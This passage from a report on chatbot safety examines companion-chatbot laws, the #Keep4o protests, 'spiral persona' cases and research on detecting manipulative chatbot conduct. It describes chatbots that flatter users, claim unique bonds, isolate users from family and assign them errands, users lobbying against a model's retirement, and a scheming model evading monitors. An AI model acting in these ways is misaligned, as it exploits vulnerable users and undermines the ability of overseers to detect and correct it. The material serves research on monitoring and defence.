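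California's law, SB 243, followed on 1 January 2026. Its text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers any AI system that gives human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes customer-service bots, most video-game characters and simple voice assistants, but probably covers ChatGPT. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes this definition as slightly broader than New York's, because it doesn't require a chatbot to remember its users or start conversations about feelings.

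Under SB 243, an operator must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report how many referral notices they issued in the previous year. This will give the public a count of notices, but not of the people who contacted a helpline.

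Both laws protect adults as well as minors. If Martin used a companion app in either state, its operator would have to respond to his May message. By August, the New York law would also require the operator to remind him that the chatbot isn't human, but he already knows that.

A chatbot can also satisfy much of the requirement in California's SB 243 by referring a user to crisis resources, without alerting anyone else. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) reports the Raine family's allegation that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never alerted his parents. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. SB 243 would not have required the company to contact his family, even after that many referrals.

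The law binds operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion platform available to a user in California. A developer who builds a companion app on OpenAI's models is an operator under that definition. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own laptop doesn't seem to have an operator.

Lawmakers have already gone well beyond referrals, but mainly for minors:

| Law | Status | Rule that bears most on recruitment | Whom the rule protects |
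|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | In force since November 2025 | Detect and respond to signs of suicide or self-harm | All users |
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts | All users |
| New York, Article 48 | Starts 1 January 2027 | No encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help | Minors |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Starts 1 January 2027 | No soliciting gifts or spending as the price of keeping the relationship | Minors |
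| California, SB 1119 | Signed September 2026 | Lasting memory off by default, and two hours of use a day | Children, or everyone if the operator prefers |

Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) lists New York rules that cover much of what the chatbot does to Martin. The rules also prohibit flattery, claims of a personal relationship and the use of personal information from earlier sessions. Washington's rule, quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, comes closest to covering a chatbot's request for a favour, but it concerns money and gifts and wouldn't obviously cover opening an account. Neither state's rules protect Martin, because he is 47.

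Martin might benefit from the new California law by accident. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that operators must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. If the operator of Martin's app chose not to check ages, it would have to keep the two-hour limit on his account until it knew he was an adult.

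MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states that had enacted companion-chatbot laws by mid-2026. The broader laws may be difficult to enforce. In the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum points out that New York's law leaves several terms vague or undefined, so the line between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behaviour is unclear.

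On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) each sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports their allegations that ChatGPT encouraged young people to harm themselves, reinforced delusions and helped plan violence, and that OpenAI misled users about its safety. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

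Texas sued nine days later. Its petition, described in IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*, alleges that OpenAI's age checks are inadequate and that its parental controls are optional and send alerts only in limited circumstances. It cites a warning from Common Sense Media that ChatGPT for Teens could give parents false confidence in those alerts. OpenAI disputes the testing, arguing that some of it may have happened before the controls were fully active. Texas wants the court to bar minors in the state from using ChatGPT and to require an independent safety review before OpenAI releases new models there.

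No court has established any of these claims. A victory for the states would change ChatGPT directly, but it wouldn't bind the companion apps or affect a model that somebody has already downloaded.

### Users who side with the model

Some people the safeguards do reach don't want them. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

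*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days that August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users had named it, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Losing the ability to choose seems to have moved users from private grief to public protest. Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, about half made demands about rights or consent, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no such language. Language about grief and attachment did not rise similarly. However, 31 posts is a small sample, and people who post under a protest hashtag don't represent ChatGPT's users well.

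The next dispute, in late September 2025, was over a safeguard that routed sensitive conversations to another model. Wu collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. About a fifth of the posts that made a demand called for an end to interventions in the model's behaviour, a category that includes routing and other safety mechanisms. Many of these posts argued that the alternatives were inadequate. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts and has not finished checking how reliably it did so.

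OpenAI kept the routing. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so two weeks later. Posting reached its highest level around that date, but this time the company did not reverse its decision.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem in itself. This happened with GPT-4o, apparently without any plan on the model's part. Its users wrote petitions on their own initiative, and their efforts kept an unusually flattering model in service for six months. If a model had its own aims, supporters like these would be useful to it even if it never asked them for anything.

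### Spiral personas

Another group of users did take on work for their chatbots. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts and found a recurring pattern, mostly among GPT-4o users from April 2025 onwards. A user announces that their AI has "awakened" as a distinct character, often one preoccupied with spirals, recursion and its own consciousness. The two begin to post together, the user's earlier interests fade from the account, and the character then starts a project.

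Lopez calls these characters spiral personas. Their projects include founding online communities, building websites, campaigning for AI rights and writing manifestos, some of which are meant to end up in the training data of later models. Users also publish "seeds", prompts designed to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots, and "spores", files describing one character so that it can reappear elsewhere. Lopez found it fairly common for users to move a character to another company's model, often at the AI's suggestion.

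Building a website for a chatbot is close to what Martin starts doing in August. If Lopez is right, many people have already reached the stage of running errands, and hardly any of those errands would set off a crisis detector. When the user moves to another company, the user can bring a file that describes the character, but the flags on the old account and any safety summary stay with the first company.

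However, the account has serious weaknesses as evidence. It is one person's reading of public posts, without a count of cases or a systematic sample, and people keen to show off an awakened AI are the easiest to find. Lopez obtained few transcripts, and in those the user had often started with a prompt meant to produce such a character, so some users got what they had asked for. Without the full conversations, it is usually impossible to tell whether the person or the chatbot proposed the project. Lopez also reports that many cases are benign, that psychosis is the exception, and that activity fell noticeably after August 2025.

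In an early reply, one critic objected that the post describes the texts closely but barely examines what the people believe. Someone who thinks a sentient being is in trouble might naturally post strange messages on its behalf, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism. Another commenter thought it useful to study how the pattern spreads without first settling what the people spreading it believe.

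Lopez answered that many of these people act partly from an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged, and that a relationship can be parasitic even if the human consents to it. This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the characters want anything. Lopez's best guess is that most of the behaviour emerged without malice, which would make it unplanned exploitation on a larger scale than the individual cases in the news.

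Lopez and Lai seem to disagree about how readily people move a companion elsewhere. Lai found few posts about doing so, because many users thought their companion's identity depended on GPT-4o and OpenAI. The papers may differ because Lai sampled posts from people campaigning to get a model back in the first days after suddenly losing it, while Lopez looked for people who had spent months building something around a character.

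### The case against being protected

It would be easy to treat the protesters as further proof of the problem, but some of their objections are good ones.

OpenAI's router replaced a model that adults had chosen, and often paid for, without their consent and without telling them at the time of the switch. One user in Lai's study wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The company could have displayed a short notice with each switch and still protected people in danger.

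The switch to a crisis response may itself do harm. If Martin writes something he has been unable to tell anyone, and the reply comes in an unfamiliar voice with a phone number, he may feel that he has been handed off for saying the wrong thing. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens or how much harm it does, but many people who are in no danger face this risk, because false alarms are common when a condition is rare. The switch can also weaken the safeguard, because a user who learns that certain words change who answers him will stop using them, and those words are the detector's best evidence.

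The attachment may also help some users. Lai quotes people who say GPT-4o comforted them or saved them from depression. These testimonials were written during a protest and can't establish a medical benefit. Still, a person with no one else to talk to may be worse off when a flawed companion disappears. In about 3,600 of the posts in Wu's collection, people objected to users being portrayed as addicted, delusional or something similar.

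The privacy objection applies most clearly to age checks, which can require adults to hand over identity documents before they can have a private conversation. Senator Alex Padilla voted for the GUARD Act but worried about the security of the data it would require companies to collect. According to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says even the narrowed bill threatens privacy and free expression. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues against age verification and blanket bans and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Human review also reduces privacy, because someone at the company may read what a user wrote in despair.

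An advocate of stronger safeguards can answer that an exploited person's approval shouldn't count for much. By August, Martin would probably sign a petition to keep his chatbot, since it has given him a purpose and taught him to distrust his brother. But a contented user whose chatbot has done nothing wrong might sign it too. If a company treated affection for a model as a sign of manipulation, it would override the wishes of many adults to reach a few like Martin.

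### Leaving, opting out and campaigning

How easily an attached user can undo the safeguards depends on which way out they take.

The quickest way for Martin to get away from the safeguards is to leave. He can open an account with another company in a few minutes, and that company won't have any record of what he wrote in May. But leaving usually separates him from the old model too. If he copies a description of his companion into the new chatbot, the new model may imitate the companion's voice without sharing whatever flaw or aim produced its behaviour. The description could still pass on the flattering story, or even an instruction to continue the project. Moving to an app that uses the same model through the developer interface is more dangerous, because he keeps the model but loses most of the safeguards.

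Users can opt out of the measures that involve another person by dismissing a crisis banner, unlinking a parent's account or never naming a trusted contact. The detector and the check on replies still run, and the company can still report a threat. To avoid these while staying with the same product, a user has to watch what they write, which is easy for someone who no longer feels desperate.

Campaigning has had the weakest effect. It won GPT-4o six more months in ChatGPT but didn't stop the routing or the model's final retirement. It also takes thousands of people, while one person can leave or opt out in an evening. It may have more influence before a safeguard exists, if a company that remembers the reaction to its router builds something less intrusive or nothing at all.

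## Would watching the model's conduct work better than watching the user's distress?

By August, a crisis detector would find almost nothing in Martin's own messages. The chatbot's messages are more revealing, because the chatbot has turned him against his brother, told him he is needed and given him an errand.

A conduct detector would flag a chatbot that claims a special bond with the user, discourages contact with other people, confirms that the user has a mission, or assigns tasks. It would not look for signs that the user is in danger. Existing classifiers check replies only for broken rules, and each of the chatbot's replies to Martin might pass.

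### Disempowerment in Claude's conversations

The largest attempt to measure something similar is the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so they mainly rated the potential for each kind of harm:

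- Reality distortion, such as Claude confirming a user's belief in a government plot.
- Value judgment distortion, such as a user relying on Claude to say who is a good person.
- Action distortion, such as a user letting Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. It also summarised the behaviour it found, and software grouped the summaries so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats. More than 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient on a four-level scale, since a severe case rated as moderate counts as agreement.

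Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Users showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018 percent.

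The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About 8 percent of these had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of conversations about software. Claude distorted reality mostly by agreeing with users and seldom by inventing things. It confirmed some users' beliefs that they were under surveillance or had a divine calling. It also called some users' partners "toxic" and told the users to block them.

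The thumbs-up ratings mentioned earlier were above average for conversations in which a user had adopted a false belief, and well below average for those in which a user had acted against their values. This is partly because regret is one of the signs that someone has acted against their values. A company that waits for complaints may therefore hear from someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote, but not from someone who still believes in his mission.

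The study's action scale doesn't distinguish a break-up message that the user asked Claude to write from an errand that Claude proposed for its own benefit, which is the distinction that matters most for recruitment.

### Nineteen chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined a much smaller group in more detail. The Stanford-led team collected chat logs from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, many of them through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

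They developed 28 codes, 18 for the chatbot's messages and 10 for the user's. The chatbot codes include claiming a unique connection with the user, attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas, explaining away counterevidence and claiming to be sentient. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message together with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted.

In these logs, the chatbot's conduct was far easier to find than the user's distress. Only 69 messages expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to self-harm, and 3 of the 19 people wrote five or more of them. Gemini flagged nearly 20,000 messages in which the chatbot claimed a unique connection, and 17 of the 19 logs contained at least five. One user showed the chatbot articles and friends' accounts that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user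 that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

A detector that looked for this conduct would have had many chances to flag it. But Moore and colleagues kept only logs that showed delusions and had no comparison group, so the study can't show how often the detector would flag other people's conversations. They warn that their codes describe what happened to these people and can't be used to identify a delusional conversation.

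They also compared Gemini's flags with the majority view of three human raters, using 20 messages for each code:

| What the chatbot does | Flags that the human raters confirmed |
|---|---|
| Claims to be sentient | 13 of 14 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 11 of 12 |
| Claims a unique connection | 7 of 11 |
| Attributes grand significance | 4 of 13 |
| Discourages contact with other people | No code |
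| Assigns tasks | No code |

The samples are tiny, but claims of sentience seem much easier to detect than flattery about a mission. The human raters agreed only slightly better than chance on what counted as grand significance, so people would have to define it more clearly before a detector could learn it.

The last two rows are closest to recruitment. Liao and colleagues partly covered the first of these by counting replies that displaced a user's human relationships. *AICompanionBench* (2026), which tests language models as judges of companion chatbots, includes a category for chatbots that try to exert undue influence. Tasks that a chatbot assigns for its own purposes remain the largest gap.

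### How a belief builds up

Moore and colleagues' coder saw only four messages at a time, but a false belief can grow over weeks. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe how this could happen in *Technological folie à deux*, named after a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion. In their account, a user mentions a suspicion and a chatbot trained to please agrees. The user becomes more certain and writes more confidently, and the chatbot bases its next reply on that message.

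In 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work, GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is weak evidence about people, because both sides were the same model following assigned personalities.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, found a similar loop in the chat logs of real people who had shown delusional thinking. They fitted a statistical model in which each side's influence builds up and fades over time. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users lasted longer. The largest effect over time was the chatbot's influence on its own later messages.

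If this holds more widely, it is a good reason to watch the chatbot, because its own messages are the most persistent part of the loop. It also suggests that a company could intervene gently by starting a new conversation without the old messages or memories. This would remove much of the material that keeps the chatbot's replies consistent with its earlier ones, and it would not require calling Martin's brother. However, Martin might paste the old story back in.

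### Reading whole conversations

A single message is a poor basis for flagging a conversation. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined 114 conversations with Character.AI and Replika, excluding role play. Behaviour linked to emotional overreliance appeared in 63.2 percent of the conversations but in only 9.8 percent of the users' messages. A detector that reacted to one sign would flag most of these conversations, so the paper recommends acting on signs that recur and reinforce one another.

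In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) turned 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios and ran them with four models. An AI judge decided that 37 percent of the replies it classified made further harm more likely. But the judge read each reply without the conversation history, so it could detect a cruel answer more easily than a gradual effort to turn someone against their brother.

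A system from the company Sword Health does follow the whole conversation. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, describe its three parts:

1. A small classifier reads each user message together with everything before it and sorts it as safe, self-harm or harm to others.
2. If it finds a risk, a reasoning model checks whether the danger is real and current, and rules out things like metaphors.
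3. If the risk is confirmed, the system gives the chat model instructions written for that kind of danger.

Five psychologists assessed the system on 662 simulated conversations. It caught 92 percent of the risky ones and wrongly flagged about 15 percent of the safe ones. It did no worse in longer conversations. With the system on, the estimated chance of a response the psychologists considered appropriate rose from 28 to 88 percent for the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B and from 63 to 89 percent for GPT-5-chat.

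This shows that a detector can use a conversation's history without losing accuracy, at least up to the test's limit of 50 turns. But the system only judges the user's danger. It would overlook a chatbot that recruited a contented user, and it doesn't connect one conversation with the next. A developer could keep the two-stage design but have the classifier score the chatbot's replies and the reasoning model check whether the signs form a pattern. The third part would need replacing, because a misaligned model might ignore the instructions.

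Companies can also test conduct before they release a model. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, has one AI model hold long conversations with the model under test while another scores the results. The behaviours scored include encouragement of user delusion. Anthropic admits that such scores are "inherently reductive", and *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that results can change with the background information the auditing model receives. A model may also behave better if it detects the test, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses more realistic scenarios to try to prevent detection.

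### Warmth, role play and good advice

Exploitation is probably so rare that even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms, just as a crisis detector would. When Moore and colleagues tested their coder on randomly chosen messages, 30 of its 49 flags were wrong, even though delusions were common in the logs.

Requiring several signs at once helps a great deal. Suppose a chatbot is exploiting 10 users in a million. Each of the four signs appears in 80 percent of their chats and in 2 percent of everyone else's, and the signs occur independently:

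| What triggers a flag | Exploited users flagged, out of 10 | Other users flagged per million |
|---|---|---|
| One particular sign | 8 | about 20,000 |
| Two particular signs | 6 | 400 |
| All four signs | 4 | fewer than 1 |
| All four, if 1 user in 10,000 enjoys role play that contains them all | 4 | about 100 |

The last row shows the weakness of this approach. In a spy story, the special bond, the secrecy, the mission and the tasks all appear together, so the signs aren't independent. Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision to help their coder distinguish role play from sincere statements. Excluding role play would be risky, because one of their participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

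Some of the four signs can also be part of good advice. Sharma and colleagues found that some users were living with domestic violence, and a chatbot that encourages someone to leave a violent partner has good reason to discourage contact with that partner. A company that punished every such reply might make its chatbot useless to people who need support.

The best sign of exploitation is probably the task the model asks the user to do. A misaligned model can avoid suicidal users and tone down its flattery, but it can't recruit a helper without eventually asking for something. Many harmless conversations also lead to a web-hosting account, so a detector would have to check where the idea came from. Martin's account would make sense if he had said in June that he wanted a website for a consulting business. If the chatbot suggested it first and it served no aim he had mentioned, it would deserve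 a closer look. This test would usually flag a spy story too, but few stories require the reader to open a real account.

### Privacy and the company's own interest

A detector that follows a pattern over weeks requires the company to process a great deal of private conversation. Moore and colleagues suggest letting crisis responders review flagged chats and speak to the user directly, which would expose intimate messages to strangers. The Stanford HAI article *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) acknowledges that privacy concerns could prevent the use of such detectors.

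One advantage of watching the model's conduct is that the company can correct the model without knowing who the user is. It could automatically search a sample of conversations for patterns, as Sharma and colleagues did. If 10 conversations in a million involved recruitment, a sample as large as theirs would contain about 15. False alarms would also do less harm, because they would take up reviewers' time but wouldn't frighten any families. Retraining the model might come too late to help Martin, but it could protect later users.

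Watching the model's conduct would still work only if the company wanted to find the problem. Unlike a distress flag, which suggests that a user needs help, a conduct flag is evidence that the product misbehaved, and a family's lawyers may later ask for it. Users may also like the behaviour, as the thumbs-up ratings suggest, and OpenAI has already released one flattering model despite some testers' doubts.

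Outsiders can reduce this conflict of interest. In 2025 Anthropic tested OpenAI's models alongside its own and reported concerns about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3. Dohnány and colleagues propose a public reporting system modelled on Britain's "yellow card" scheme for the side effects of medicines. Martin's brother could file a report without access to the chats.

The user could also run the detector. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that highlights manipulative wording in a chatbot's reply, names the tactic and suggests a possible hidden incentive. In June, such a notice might have made Martin wonder why the chatbot kept mentioning his brother, but by August he would probably dismiss it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) similarly notes that spotting manipulation and resisting it may be separate problems, and adds that repeated warnings compete for the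 user's attention.

### A fair trial

Nobody appears to have tested a conduct detector against a crisis detector on the same conversations. A useful test would need cases that look alike but call for different answers:

| Test case | Should the detector flag it? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot recruits a lonely user over several weeks | Yes |
| The same, but the user mentions suicide in the first week | Yes |
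| A user writes a spy thriller with the chatbot as handler | No |
| A warm companion encourages the user to ring his family | No |
| A chatbot advises someone to leave a violent partner | No |
| A user asks for help in launching his own website | No |

The simulated users should resemble real people. *AI Psychosis* (2026) does this by building them from individuals' past Reddit posts and including a matched comparison group. The test should use two versions of the recruiting chatbot, one that has merely learned to please users and one that has information about the detector and tries to evade it. A detector that catches only the first version would still be useful, but that result wouldn't be evidence that it guards against a scheming model.

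Both detectors should be allowed the same number of flags per million users, because a detector that flags more people will catch more cases. They should be scored mainly on how many users they find before the first task, because a flag in June is much more useful than one raised after Martin has opened the account.

The detector's developers should also build it from a different company's model, which is less likely to share the chat model's flaws. Sharma and colleagues used one Claude model to judge conversations with other Claude models, which was convenient, but the judge may have shared their flaws. The chat model's developers should not train it against the detector before the trial, since that could teach it to hide the signs the detector looks for.

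If the detector passed, a company could run it silently on real conversations for a few months while outside reviewers checked an anonymised sample of flagged and unflagged chats. This would give the first realistic false-alarm rate, but it wouldn't show that the flagged conduct harms anyone. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for chatbot behaviour that psychologists consider a precursor of harm, acknowledges the same limitation and notes that measuring harm would require following users over time. Researchers could ask consenting users some months later whether they had done anything for a chatbot that they now regretted, although Martin might sincerely answer no.
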